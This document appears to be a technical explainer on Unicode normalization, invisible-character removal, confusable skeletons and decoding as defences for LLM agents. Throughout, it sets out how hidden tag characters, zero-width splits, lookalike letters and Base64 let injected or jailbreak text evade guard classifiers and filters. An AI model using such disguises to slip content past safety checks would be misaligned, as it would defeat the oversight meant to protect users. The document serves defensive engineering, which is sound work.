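# Unicode normalization, invisible-character removal and bounded decoding as input defences for LLM agents

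## How the same text can look different to a person, a safety check and a model

Unicode normalization, invisible-character removal and bounded decoding are three ways of cleaning text before a safety check reads it. Developers use them to protect AI agents, which are large language models (LLMs) connected to software that lets them act, such as by sending email or running code. Normalization converts equivalent ways of storing the same text into a single form. Removal deletes characters that are invisible on screen. Bounded decoding undoes encodings such as Base64, which represents any data with 64 plain characters, and stops at fixed limits. The safety check then tests whether the cleaned text is harmful or contains an instruction that someone planted for the agent to follow.

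These defences are needed because the same text can take more than one form. A person sees shapes, a keyword filter compares the numbers that encode characters, and a language model processes chunks of characters called tokens. These forms usually match, but they can differ.

### One word from screen to model

A computer stores the word "funding" as seven numbers, one per letter. Most software now takes those numbers from Unicode, a standard that aims to cover every writing system. The number that Unicode assigns to a character is its code point. People write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix "U+", so "funding" is U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0069 U+006E U+0067. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the standard's design. Most are still empty. The Unicode Consortium (2026) gave a total of 172,848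 encoded characters in its announcement of the test release of version 18.0.

Code points still have to become bytes, and the web usually does this with UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each character. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) gives the rules. Code points up to U+007F, which cover the unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation known as ASCII, take one byte with the same value, so "funding" is 66 75 6E 64 69 6E 67. For higher code points, the first byte starts with as many 1 bits as the sequence has bytes, each later byte starts with the bits 10, and the remaining bits, joined together, make up the code point. The Cyrillic letter "і" (U+0456) becomes D1 96.

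UTF-16, the other common method, works in units of two bytes. Code points up to U+FFFF fit into one unit, so "funding" takes fourteen bytes instead of seven. Higher code points need two units, called a surrogate pair. Software subtracts hexadecimal 10000 from the code point, splits the resulting 20 bits in half, then adds D800 to the first half and DC00 to the second. *Character encodings*, an introduction from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of U+233B4, a Chinese character meaning "stump of tree", whose UTF-16 bytes are D8 4C DF B4. Unicode reserves the surrogate values, so they never stand for characters by themselves.

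Some invisible characters have code points far above U+FFFF, which UTF-16 stores as surrogate pairs, with two units per code point. A filter that checks UTF-16 text one unit at a time reads each half of a pair separately, so a rule that lists the full code points will not match.

A person sees glyphs, the shapes that a font draws. Glyphs and code points do not match one to one. W3C notes that the Vietnamese letter "ề" can consist of three code points, a plain "e" and two accents. Some family emoji are several person emoji joined by invisible characters. Different code points can also share one shape, and some code points have no shape.

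A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and passes the number of each piece to the model. The model therefore doesn't receive glyphs or, in most systems, single letters. Common words tend to be one piece, while rare strings are split into several, in many tokenizers down to single bytes. "Funding" may well be one token, but an invisible character inside it can change that. In its analysis of a 2026 phishing campaign that used this trick on the same word, Microsoft suggests that a classifier's tokenizer might produce "fun", an unexpected character and "ding". This is plausible but was not measured, and the split will vary between tokenizers.

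*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested programs that detect AI-written text by inserting zero-width characters, which take up no space on the line. Readers would see no difference between the original and altered text, but the similarity of the stored versions, measured by the three-character sequences they shared, was 0.000.

### What enters an agent's context, and what the check reads

An agent's model works from a context, a single running sequence of tokens that contains all of its input. The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's message and text from elsewhere: web pages the agent retrieved, output from tools such as a search engine, descriptions of what each tool does, and notes the agent saved to memory in earlier sessions. The model generates either a reply or a tool call. If it generates a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the output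 to the context and runs the model again.

LLM agents receive instructions and data in the same channel. Developers label the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Someone writing a web page can address the agent directly in text that human visitors won't notice. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks through social-media content, covers text that styling pushes off the screen, descriptions attached to images, and lookalike characters.

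In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its own rules, and the hostile text arrives in the user's message. An injection can arrive through any of the other routes, including memory, where a disguised sentence may sit for weeks before the agent loads it again. Both attacks use much the same disguises, but cleaning only the user's message does nothing about injections in web pages.

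Safety checks have the same coverage problem. A developer might screen user messages and retrieved pages but not tool descriptions. The check itself generally takes one of three forms.

- A pattern rule searches for fixed strings, or for strings of a certain build. It is fast and predictable, and it matches code points exactly, so a single foreign code point inside "funding" is enough to defeat a rule that looks for "funding".
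- A trained classifier is a model whose only job is to label text as safe or unsafe. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, study two of them, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters. Such a classifier, often called a guard, reads the prompt before the main model does or alongside it.
- A judge model is a general LLM that a developer prompts to assess a text. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, tried GPT-5 in this role on jailbreak attempts. A judge may see through disguises that stop a small classifier, but it costs more per text.

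### Where a disguise does its work

A disguise succeeds when the check fails to recognise a text that the model can still interpret. Text that neither can interpret is only noise, and the check has a fair chance of catching anything it can recognise. A developer who upgrades the agent's model but keeps the old check may therefore allow more disguises to succeed, because the new model may interpret text that the old one could not.

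Some gap between what a filter and a model can read may be unavoidable. According to an impossibility result, no filter much faster than the model it protects can tell every adversarial prompt from every benign one. Zhang and colleagues report that Fairoze and colleagues built on this result in 2026, creating prompts that the model can decipher but such a filter cannot. Swapping a few letters is a much simpler attack, and defenders can do a good deal to counter it.

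A guard may pass a disguised harmful prompt because it cannot read the text, or because it reads the text but does not act on the harmful content. To distinguish these failures, Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple detector to each of the two guards' internal activity on plain prompts, so that it could tell harmful content from harmless, and then applied it to disguised prompts. With text interleaved with zero-width characters, the harmful content was recoverable from the internal activity but the guard still returned "safe" for 8 in 100 harmful prompts with one guard and 7 in 100 with the other. For real ciphers, the method could not tell which failure had occurred, and a detector of this kind shows only that information is present, not that the guard uses it. More training on verdicts might fix the second failure but not the first. Cleaning can help with both because it gives the guard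 ordinary text to judge.

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "decode gap" for the wider problem that a guard classifies the surface form of its input rather than its meaning.

Even when a model cannot read a string unaided, an agent with a code interpreter can run a decoder on it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that models that otherwise ignored invisible characters could decode them when given access to tools. Any later program that interprets the text poses the same risk. A check therefore has to anticipate how everything downstream will interpret the text, which is hard to do with a keyword list.

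### Four families of disguise

Giarrusso and colleagues list "Encoding & Obfuscation" as one of seven families of jailbreak technique, alongside others such as role play and persuasion. It covers several mechanisms that need different remedies, and for text cleaning it helps to separate four. Here is the word "funding" in plain text and under each of the four mechanisms.

| Form | Example | What a person sees | Size in UTF-8 |
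|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | funding | the word | 7 bytes |
| Variant characters | ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ (fullwidth letters, U+FF46 and so on) | the word, widely spaced | 21 bytes |
| Lookalikes | fundіng (with Cyrillic U+0456 for "i") | the word | 8 bytes |
| Invisible characters | fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding | the word | 11 bytes |
| Encodings | ZnVuZGluZw== (Base64) | a jumble of letters | 12 bytes |

Variant characters are styled or resized copies of ordinary ones. According to the Unicode Consortium, Unicode includes fullwidth letters from older East Asian character sets so that text can be converted from those sets to Unicode and back without loss. Superscripts also have their own code points. This family is manageable because Unicode publishes a table that maps most variants, including fullwidth letters, to their ordinary characters.

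Unicode does not treat lookalike characters as equivalent, so normalization does not merge them. In most fonts the Latin "o", the Cyrillic "о" and the Greek omicron are hard or impossible to tell apart, but the Unicode Consortium deliberately keeps them separate because they belong to three scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing transcriptions, defines lookalikes as characters that look alike but cannot be normalized to the same code point. Replacing lookalikes with the intended characters takes a separate table and some judgement about which language the writer was using.

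Microsoft describes two uses of invisible characters. One is to hide a visible word from a filter. In the table, a single invisible character splits "funding", so a filter searching for that word finds only "fun" and "ding". The other is to hide whole sentences from people. The tag characters, in the block from U+E0000 to U+E007F, include an invisible copy of all printable ASCII, so a writer can use them to store an instruction that no person will see but that is still available to the model.

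Encodings such as Base64 and the percent codes in web addresses replace the entire string. In percent codes, "funding" can appear as %66%75%6E%64%69%6E%67, which is its UTF-8 bytes in hexadecimal with a percent sign before each. A person notices that something is odd but cannot read the text. Many models can read it, at least in common encodings, and any program with a decoder can too.

A safety check can catch some kinds of disguised text and miss others. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper about agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner detected lookalike characters, zero-width characters and fullwidth letters. The scanner missed instructions written in Base64 or percent-encoding, which it would have needed to decode first.

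### One form before matching

The remedy is to convert text to a single form, which programmers call the canonical form, before comparing it with anything. Microsoft phrases this as "normalize before you match", though the advice is much older than language models.

In July 2000, Crypto-Gram (2000), the newsletter of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, warned that simple validators would let through Unicode text that later software would interpret as having a special meaning. It concluded that "Unicode is just too complex to ever be secure." That October, Microsoft (2000) announced that a "canonicalization error" in its IIS web server let visitors reach files outside the public folders and run programs.

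Yergeau explains that the full stop has one legal form in UTF-8, the single byte 2E, but a decoder that doesn't check for this will also accept a two-byte form padded with zeros. A server that searched the raw bytes of an address for "/../", which moves up to the parent folder, would miss a full stop written this way and then produce "/../" when it decoded the address. A virus used this trick against web servers in 2001. Microsoft's *Overlong UTF-8 Escapes Bite* names the Nimda worm as one that exploited this class of bug.

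Yergeau also describes a milder version of the problem that needs no illegal bytes. An "é" can be one code point, U+00E9, or an "e" followed by a combining accent, U+0065 U+0301. Both are correct and look the same, but a program that compares code points will treat them as different, which is a problem if the string is a name on an access list. He recommends Unicode normalization to fix this.

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has listed the general mistake since 2006 as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". The entry's example is a Java program that accepts any file path beginning with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes this check but resolves to the top of the file system. The corrected program resolves the path first and then checks the result.

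That fix works because each path leads to one definite location in the file system, which the check can look up. Nobody has a function that takes a string and returns how a language model will interpret it, so cleaning text for an agent means approximating that function with rules.

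## What NFKC does to a string

Unicode already has rules for one of the four families of disguise, the variant characters, in a normalization form called NFKC. Platforms such as Java, Perl and Windows have normalization built in. The main description of NFKC is the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), better known as Annex 15, whose current text accompanies Unicode 18.0.

NFKC turns the fullwidth "ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ" into "funding", but it also turns "2⁵", which is 32, into "25". Both changes come from the same table, and the standard doesn't let an implementation leave entries out, so a defender who wants fullwidth letters converted also has to deal with superscripts becoming ordinary digits.

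### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence between strings. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, which should look and behave alike wherever software displays them correctly. For example, the two ways of storing "é" are canonically equivalent. So are the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9), as well as a Korean syllable and the sequence of its letters.

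Compatibility equivalence is looser. It links characters that are essentially the same but may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9. A no-break space looks like an ordinary space but prevents a line break, so the two are only compatibility equivalents.

NFKC looks up these replacements in a data file and does not compare the shapes of characters. The file has a field for each character's decomposition mapping, which is the character or characters that can replace it. The Unicode Consortium's documentation of the character database lists sixteen tags, such as "wide" and "circle", that mark a mapping as a compatibility mapping. A mapping without a tag is canonical. The entry for the fullwidth "ｆ" has the tag "wide" and the code point 0066, the ordinary "f".

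Two strings are canonical equivalents if they become identical after software applies every possible canonical mapping and sorts the accents. They are compatibility equivalents if they become identical when the software applies compatibility mappings as well. Canonical equivalents are therefore always compatibility equivalents too.

### Decompose, sort, recompose

NFKC has three steps, which the Unicode Consortium specifies in the standard's chapter on conformance.

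1. **Decomposition.** The software replaces each character with its mapping, then does the same to the result until no mapping applies. It has to repeat this because a mapping can lead to a character that has a mapping of its own. Korean syllables are the exception to the table lookup: there are 11,172 of them, and a short calculation on the code point gives their parts.
2. **Ordering.** Every character has a combining class, a number from 0 to 254. Ordinary letters have class 0 and never move. Most accents that go above a letter have class 230, and most that go below have 220. Wherever a mark comes directly before another with a lower class above 0, the software swaps the two, and it continues until no such pair is left. Marks of the same class keep their order, because two accents above one letter would stack differently if they changed places.
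3. **Recomposition.** The software moves through the string from the second character. For each character it looks back to the nearest earlier one with class 0. If Unicode has a single character canonically equivalent to that pair, the software puts it in the earlier position and deletes the later character. This can skip over marks in between, unless one of them has a class at least as high as the later character's, or a character of class 0 stands in the way.

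Recomposition uses only canonical mappings, so it never undoes the compatibility mappings. For example, the ligature "ﬃ" becomes three letters and stays that way. Unicode also excludes some characters with canonical mappings from recomposition, including the ohm sign, which always becomes an omega.

Each of the other three normalization forms omits part of NFKC. NFC applies only the canonical mappings, NFKD stops after the ordering step without recomposing, and NFD omits both the compatibility mappings and recomposition. In the names, D stands for decomposition, C for composition, and K for compatibility, because C was already used.

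### One string in four forms

The string "ẛ̣" shows all the differences. It consists of U+1E9B, a long s (an old form of s) with a dot above, followed by U+0323, a combining dot below.

| Step | Canonical mappings only | Both kinds of mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1E9B 0323 | 1E9B 0323 |
| Split off the dot above | 017F 0307 0323 | 017F 0307 0323 |
| Replace the long s | no canonical mapping | 0073 0307 0323 |
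| Sort the marks | 017F 0323 0307 (**NFD**) | 0073 0323 0307 (**NFKD**) |
| Recompose with the dot below | no such character | 1E63 0307 |
| Recompose with the dot above | 1E9B 0323 (**NFC**) | 1E69 (**NFKC**) |

U+1E9B has a canonical mapping to a long s (U+017F) followed by a dot above (U+0307). The long s has a compatibility mapping to "s" (U+0073), which NFD and NFC do not apply. The dot above has combining class 230 and the dot below has 220, so the ordering step puts the dot below first.

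In the left column, the dot below stays separate because Unicode has no long s with a dot below. The dot above can still combine with the long s, because the dot below has a lower combining class and doesn't block it. NFC therefore returns the original string. In the right column, "s" and the dot below form "ṣ" (U+1E63), which then combines with the dot above to form "ṩ" (U+1E69). NFKC has turned two code points into one and replaced the long s with an ordinary s, but it does not strip accents, so both dots remain.

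U+1E9B is useful for testing even without the extra dot. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization*, it is one of only three characters with a different result in each of the four forms. A developer can find out which form a library function applies by passing it this character.

### What NFKC folds together

The table gives a sample of the characters that NFKC replaces. NFC leaves every one of them as it is.

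| Kind | Before | After | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullwidth letter | ｆ (U+FF46) | f (U+0066) | wide |
| Mathematical letter | 𝐟 (U+1D41F) | f (U+0066) | font |
| Circled digit | ① (U+2460) | 1 (U+0031) | circle |
| Ligature | ﬁ (U+FB01) | fi (U+0066 U+0069) | compat |
| Superscript | ⁵ (U+2075) | 5 (U+0035) | super |
| No-break space | U+00A0 | space (U+0020) | noBreak |
| Roman numeral | Ⅳ (U+2163) | IV (U+0049 U+0056) | compat |
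| Fraction | ½ (U+00BD) | 1⁄2 (U+0031 U+2044 U+0032) | fraction |
| Halfwidth katakana | ｶ (U+FF76) | カ (U+30AB) | narrow |

The mathematical letters matter most for disguises in English. Unicode includes alphabets in bold, italic, script and other styles so that mathematicians can use each style for a different quantity, and people also use them to decorate names on social media. Each letter of "funding" has at least fifteen variants: one fullwidth, one circled and thirteen mathematical. Counting the plain letter, there are at least sixteen choices for each of the seven letters, which gives at least 268,435,456 spellings. Putting them all in a keyword list would be impractical, but NFKC rewrites every one as "funding".

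It does nothing to the "fundіng" with a Cyrillic "і".

### The guarantees

The most important property of NFKC for a defender is that compatibility-equivalent strings have the same NFKC form. A pattern rule therefore needs only one spelling of a word instead of millions, as long as the rule itself is in NFKC. A rule that contains a ligature or a no-break space will never match the normalized text.

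Applying NFKC a second time changes nothing. More generally, the Unicode Consortium notes that any chain of normalizations has the same result as a single one. The result is a compatibility form if any step in the chain was, and it is recomposed if the last step recomposes. Other software may have normalized an agent's input already (the macOS Finder, for example, splits the accents off letters in file names), but this doesn't affect what NFKC produces. If a later component applies NFD, it will split the accents off again, and a rule that looks for "é" as one code point will fail. Joining two normalized strings can also produce one that isn't normalized.

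Early implementations, between Unicode 3.0 and 4.0.1, needed two normalization passes before a few sequences stopped changing. A correction to the standard fixed this. None of those sequences occurs in meaningful text.

No normalization form changes ASCII text, so most program code, web addresses and Base64 strings come through intact, as does any disguise made entirely of ASCII. Other characters can turn into ASCII, however. NFKC changes the fullwidth quotation mark "＂" (U+FF02) into the ordinary one. If a tool returns JSON, a common data format that puts text between quotation marks, and a program normalizes the raw output, a fullwidth quotation mark inside a value will end the value early. It is safer to parse the JSON first and then normalize the values. NFC leaves the fullwidth quotation mark unchanged, but it does turn the Greek question mark into a semicolon and the kelvin sign into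 a "K".

### Stability and its price

Since Unicode 4.1, normalizing a string also gives the same result in any two versions that both include all of its characters. To help ensure this, the Consortium fixed the rules for recomposition at version 3.1. If it ever added a single character for a "Q" with a caron (a small v-shaped accent), NFKC would still keep the letter and the accent apart. Otherwise, text that was in NFKC before the change would no longer be in NFKC after it.

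This stability leaves defenders with permanent gaps in NFKC's coverage. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that, for historical reasons, some characters that might have had a decomposition never received one, and its policy now forbids adding one.

The guarantee does not cover characters that are not assigned in the library's version of Unicode. The library leaves these unchanged, even where a newer version of the standard maps them to ordinary letters. Annex 15 describes a stricter process, for "stabilized strings", which stops with an error if the string contains an unassigned code point. This would be a nuisance for an agent that browses the web, since a single new emoji could stop it from reading the rest of a page. Logging unassigned code points and keeping the library up to date seems better.

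Normalization libraries can also have bugs. Unicode 16.0 added characters in three scripts (Kirat Rai, Tulu-Tigalari and Gurung Khema) that can occur in normalized text but have to be split and recombined differently when certain other characters come directly before them. No earlier characters behaved this way. The algorithm already allowed for it, but some faster implementations use shortcuts that are correct only if this never happens. The Unicode Consortium publishes a file of test strings with the expected results, which a developer can run on the agent's library.

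The standard includes a shortcut that helps with long contexts. For each normalization form, every code point has the value "yes", "no" or "maybe". Software reads the string once and can stop as soon as it finds a "no" or two marks in the wrong order, because the text then needs normalizing. Otherwise, the text is already in the right form if every value is "yes", and needs further checking if any value is "maybe". The Unicode Consortium says this is many times faster than normalizing the text and comparing the two versions.

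Using the same test as an alarm would cause constant false alarms, because legitimate text also contains variant characters. The no-break space, the trademark sign, "½" and the single-character ellipsis "…" all have the value "no" for NFKC, and ordinary web pages are full of them. A long run of mathematical letters spelling out English words is a much better sign of bad intent.

### Where the meaning changes

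NFKC removes distinctions that are usually decoration and sometimes content. Numbers suffer most:

- "1½" becomes "11⁄2", so one and a half reads as eleven halves. The slash is U+2044, the fraction slash, so a rule that looks for the keyboard slash won't match it.
- "2⁵" becomes "25", and "10⁻⁶" becomes "10−6", which looks like a subtraction.
- A footnote mark merges with the number before it. "40¹ million" becomes "401 million".

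NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25", and the change can't be reversed because the input "25" gives the same output. It can also erase distinctions between letters in mathematical text. A physicist may use "H" for one quantity and "ℌ" for another, but NFKC turns both into "H". It also prevents round-trip conversion to and from many older character sets.

Annex 15 states that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text." The Unicode Consortium compares them to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps to identify the core meaning but is not always appropriate. NFKC and NFKD are safer where the set of permitted characters is small. The Consortium's FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as user names, "especially where there are security concerns."

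The text that an agent reads is general text with security concerns, so each recommendation partly applies. If NFKC changes a recipe's 1½ cups of flour to 11⁄2, this will seldom matter to a classifier looking for a planted instruction, but it could cause the model that orders the flour to buy the wrong amount. This is a good reason to apply NFKC to an inspection copy, a cleaned version of the text made for the safety check, and to be much more cautious about giving the result to the model.

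NFC changes the model's text less than NFKC does, but it still removes small differences between some Chinese characters. Unicode contains these characters twice, with slightly different shapes, to match older character sets. The duplicates have canonical mappings, so all four normalization forms replace them with the ordinary characters. Writers who need the exact shape can now add an invisible character called a variation selector after the ordinary character, and normalization preserves the selector.

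### Growth in length

Normalization can make text longer. According to the Unicode Consortium, the worst case for NFKC and NFKD is "ﷺ" (U+FDFA), a single character for an Arabic phrase that Muslims write after the name of the prophet Muhammad. NFKC replaces it with the full phrase, which is 18 code points long. The text grows to 18 times its original length in UTF-16 and 11 times in UTF-8, where the character takes three bytes and the phrase takes 33 (fifteen two-byte Arabic letters and three one-byte spaces).

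A program that accepts up to 10,000 characters may thus have to check 180,000. This factor of 18 should hold in future versions, since the Unicode Consortium guarantees that no compatibility mapping will exceed 18 characters. The Consortium also guarantees that NFC will never make a string more than three times as long in any UTF encoding.

The program should limit both the input size, to bound the work of normalization, and the output size, to bound what the safety check receives. When the output is too long, the program should reject the text or check it in parts. If it cuts off the end for the check, the model may still read the unchecked part. Each limit needs a stated unit, because 10,000 bytes and 10,000 code points can be very different amounts of text.

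NFKC can also shorten text. The fullwidth "funding" goes from 21 bytes to 7, and a halfwidth "ｶ" followed by a halfwidth voicing mark, two code points, becomes the single letter "ガ". Positions in the cleaned text therefore don't match positions in the original. If a classifier flags characters 40 to 47 of the cleaned text, a program needs a record of which original characters produced them to delete those words from the original.

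Long runs of accents can also slow normalization and force software to buffer many characters. Annex 15 gives the example of a legal Unicode string containing a digit 2, 10,000 umlauts, a dot below and a digit 3. The dot below has to move in front of all the umlauts, so software must hold 10,003 characters before it can output the result. The standard defines the ordering step as repeated swaps of neighbouring marks. Code that followed this definition literally would need 25 million swaps to sort 5,000 marks above a letter followed by 5,000 marks below it.

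For programs that can't hold so much text at once, the Consortium defines a "stream-safe" format, which allows at most 30 such marks in a row. Software enforces the limit by inserting an invisible character, U+034F, to break up longer runs. No ordinary text comes near 30, so the format leaves it unchanged. The format suits a safety pipeline less well, because a later step that deletes invisible characters would rejoin the runs. Rejecting text with longer runs is simpler and would affect almost no honest writers.

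### Folding case at the same time

NFKC preserves capital letters, so "Ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ" becomes "Funding", which a case-sensitive rule for "funding" doesn't match. It also preserves most invisible characters. Another Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, handles both. It replaces each character using a table that applies NFKC, folds case and removes characters that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, meaning that software should normally display nothing for them. It then converts the whole string to NFC. For example, given "Fun" in fullwidth letters, an invisible tag character and then "Ding", NFKC alone produces "Fun⟨U+E0020⟩Ding", while NFKC_Casefold produces "funding".

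Case folding resembles lowercasing, but it is meant for comparing strings. It changes the German "heiß" to "heiss" so that it matches "HEISS". Cherokee letters fold to capitals because Unicode had only one set of Cherokee letters until version 8.0 added lowercase forms, and the Consortium had promised not to change existing case-folding results.

Developers who fold case and then apply NFKC, instead of using NFKC_Casefold, can end up with capital letters in the result. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "㎒" (U+3392), a single square symbol for megahertz. Case folding doesn't change it because it has no lowercase form, but NFKC then turns it into "MHz", which needs another round of folding. The table for NFKC_Casefold has the extra rounds built in.

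NFKC_Casefold removes default-ignorable characters, which include zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors. It doesn't remove control characters such as null (U+0000), so a separate removal step is still needed.

The Unicode Consortium designed this case-folding operation for comparing identifiers. It also works well for pattern rules, provided the developer folds the rules in the same way. Otherwise, a rule for "Funding" would never match the folded text. The operation is less suitable for classifiers and judge models, because "US" and "us" become the same word, names lose their capitals, and a guard trained on ordinary writing may react differently to text without capitals. It would be odd to give the folded text to the agent's main model.

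NFKC_Casefold also has a weaker stability guarantee than NFKC. The set of default-ignorable characters can change between Unicode versions, and the Unicode Consortium guarantees stable results only for identifiers. A developer who uses NFKC_Casefold on whole web pages should therefore rerun the filter's tests after each Unicode upgrade.

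## Lookalike letters and other disguises that NFKC leaves in place

The Cyrillic "о" (U+043E) and the Latin "o" (U+006F) are separate letters in Unicode, so NFKC leaves both unchanged. Claims to the contrary are common. For example, *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that NFKC collapses lookalikes.

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of NFKC in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a study of watermarks that hide a signal in text by swapping characters for similar ones. They collected 8,275 possible substitutes for the characters of 40 language varieties. NFKC removed 96% of the pairs in which one character is a compatibility variant of the other, but kept 93% of the pairs from two different scripts. The first figure fell short of 100% because the Python library they used had old Unicode data that lacked 158 of the substitutes.

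The word "homoglyph" probably causes some of the confusion about what NFKC converts. *Data interference* (2025), a paper about text collections for linguists, uses it for ligatures and other variants that NFKC converts, and leaves out Unicode's own list of lookalikes. A developer who reads that NFKC handles homoglyphs may wrongly expect it to convert lookalike Cyrillic letters too. In a small test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), two scanners that normalized text before searching it each missed 15 of 24 attacks, including those with lookalike letters.

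### Seven spellings that survive

NFKC changes none of the following.

| Disguise | Example | Code points | Why it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from another script | fundіng | U+0456 for "i" | a separate Cyrillic letter |
| Lookalike from the same script | fundıng | U+0131 for "i" | a separate letter, used in Turkish |
| Small capitals | ꜰᴜɴᴅɪɴɢ | U+A730, U+1D1C and so on | no mapping |
| Filled squares | 🅵🆄🅽🅳🅸🅽🅶 | U+1F175, U+1F184 and so on | no mapping |
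| Added accents | f̶u̶n̶d̶i̶n̶g̶ | U+0336 after each letter | NFKC sorts accents but keeps them |
| Digits as letters | fund1ng | U+0031 for "i" | ASCII |
| Spaced letters | f u n d i n g | U+0020 between letters | ASCII |

NFKC's coverage can be arbitrary. For example, it converts the outlined square "🄵" (U+1F135) to "F" but leaves the filled square "🅵" (U+1F175) unchanged, because the filled one has no compatibility mapping.

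### The skeleton of a word

The Unicode Consortium addresses lookalikes in a different standard, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Unicode Technical Standard 39. The Consortium wrote it for identifiers such as user names and domain names, where someone might register a lookalike of a trusted name. The standard defines the skeleton of a string, in which one representative character, the prototype, replaces every character that looks like it. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton.

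The prototypes are in a data file called confusables.txt. A typical line is "0441 ; 0063 ; MA", which maps the Cyrillic "с" to the Latin "c". (The "MA" is a leftover from older versions and is the same on every line.) Software computes a skeleton in four steps. Here they are for "crème" with a Cyrillic first letter and a zero-width space after the "r":

| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Input | 0441 0072 200B 00E8 006D 0065 |
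| 1. Convert to NFD, which splits off the accent | 0441 0072 200B 0065 0300 006D 0065 |
| 2. Delete default-ignorable characters | 0441 0072 0065 0300 006D 0065 |
| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | 0063 0072 0065 0300 0072 006E 0065 |
| 4. Convert to NFD again | no change here |

The result reads "crèrne". In step 3 the Cyrillic "с" became a Latin "c", as intended, but "m" also became "rn", because they look alike in small type. This does no harm as long as the software converts both strings before comparing them. The ordinary "crème" also has the skeleton "crèrne", so the two words match. If a string contains right-to-left letters such as Hebrew, the software first has to put its characters in the order they appear on screen.

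For a pattern rule, the developer computes the skeleton of the forbidden word once and searches for it in the skeleton of the text. A rule containing the plain word "money" would never match, even on undisguised text, because the skeleton of "money" is "rnoney".

### What the file covers

Contributors to confusables.txt ran programs over many fonts to find characters with identical shapes. Volunteers, including native speakers of various languages, supplied further lists. The Consortium dropped the pairs that always look different at common sizes and made the rest transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. This is why the dotless "ı" matches "i", which looks the same under an accent. The Consortium accepts that this test sometimes matches too much, because measuring how close two shapes are would take far more computation and better data.

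confusables.txt has more than 6,000 entries but is incomplete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the developer paultendo found the missing characters by comparing rendered shapes. The gap is less serious than the number suggests, because 377 of the 793 imitate "l", "i" or "j", and a great many characters are little more than a vertical stroke. Some small capitals are also missing.

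The list covers other scripts less thoroughly, and Nemecek and colleagues describe it as sparse for Indian scripts and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, paultendo compared twelve scripts with each other and found 248 similar pairs between non-Latin scripts that appear in no standard. One pairs a Korean vowel with an almost identical Chinese stroke. The post is wrong that a Greek omicron in a Russian word would escape detection, because the omicron and the Russian letter it resembles both have the Latin "o" as their prototype. Some scripts have separate lists, such as *String Similarity Evaluation Data for the Thai Script* (2026), which ICANN made for judging domain names.

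The method works well on the lookalikes it covers. When Nemecek and colleagues combined the full skeleton with compatibility mappings and converted all spaces to a single form, their watermark detector did no better than chance in any of the 40 language varieties. However, they drew the substitutes from the same Unicode tables that the cleaning used, so they did not test lookalikes missing from those tables.

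### Why a skeleton should not replace the text

The Unicode Consortium says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". They are even less suitable for sentences. The digits 0 and 1 become "O" and "l", so "2010" turns into "2OlO". The lower-case words "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", and no later step can recover the original word. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a program that stores them has to recompute them after each upgrade.

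Russian fares worse, because only some of its letters resemble Latin ones. The documentation of translit, a text-cleaning library, shows its lookalike step and case folding turning "Москва" (Moscow) into "mocĸвa". A judge model could no longer read a Russian page after this treatment. Some text-processing software uses an even cruder method, decomposing the text and dropping everything that isn't ASCII. This reduces "Привет мир" ("hello world") to a single space. A safety check would then approve a blank string while the model read the original Russian.

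A skeleton is therefore a key for matching, and a classifier needs more readable text. One option is to use a short table that maps Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes to Latin letters but leaves "m", "0" and "1" alone, and to apply it only to words that mix scripts. This would change "fundіng", which contains a Cyrillic "і", to "funding", and leave "Москва", which is entirely Cyrillic, as it is.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, uses a hand-picked table of this kind. The detector's first version cleaned both its training texts and the texts it had to classify. Cleaning only the texts to be classified worked better, because the detector had been learning something useful from the disguised examples in the training data. The same may be true of a guard that looks for planted instructions, though that is a different task.

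### Where the two tables disagree

The long s, "ſ" (U+017F), looks much like an "f". NFKC maps it to "s", but confusables.txt maps it to "f". If software applies NFKC to "inveſt" before computing the skeleton, the result is "invest", and a rule that looks for "invest" matches. If it computes the skeleton directly, the result is "inveft", and the rule fails. The skeleton algorithm doesn't prevent this because it normalizes with NFD, which doesn't change the long s.

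paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, listed every such conflict in the Unicode 16.0 data. Besides the long s there are sixteen styled forms of capital "I", seven styled zeros and seven styled ones. For example, the file maps a bold mathematical "𝟏" to "l", while NFKC makes it an ordinary "1".

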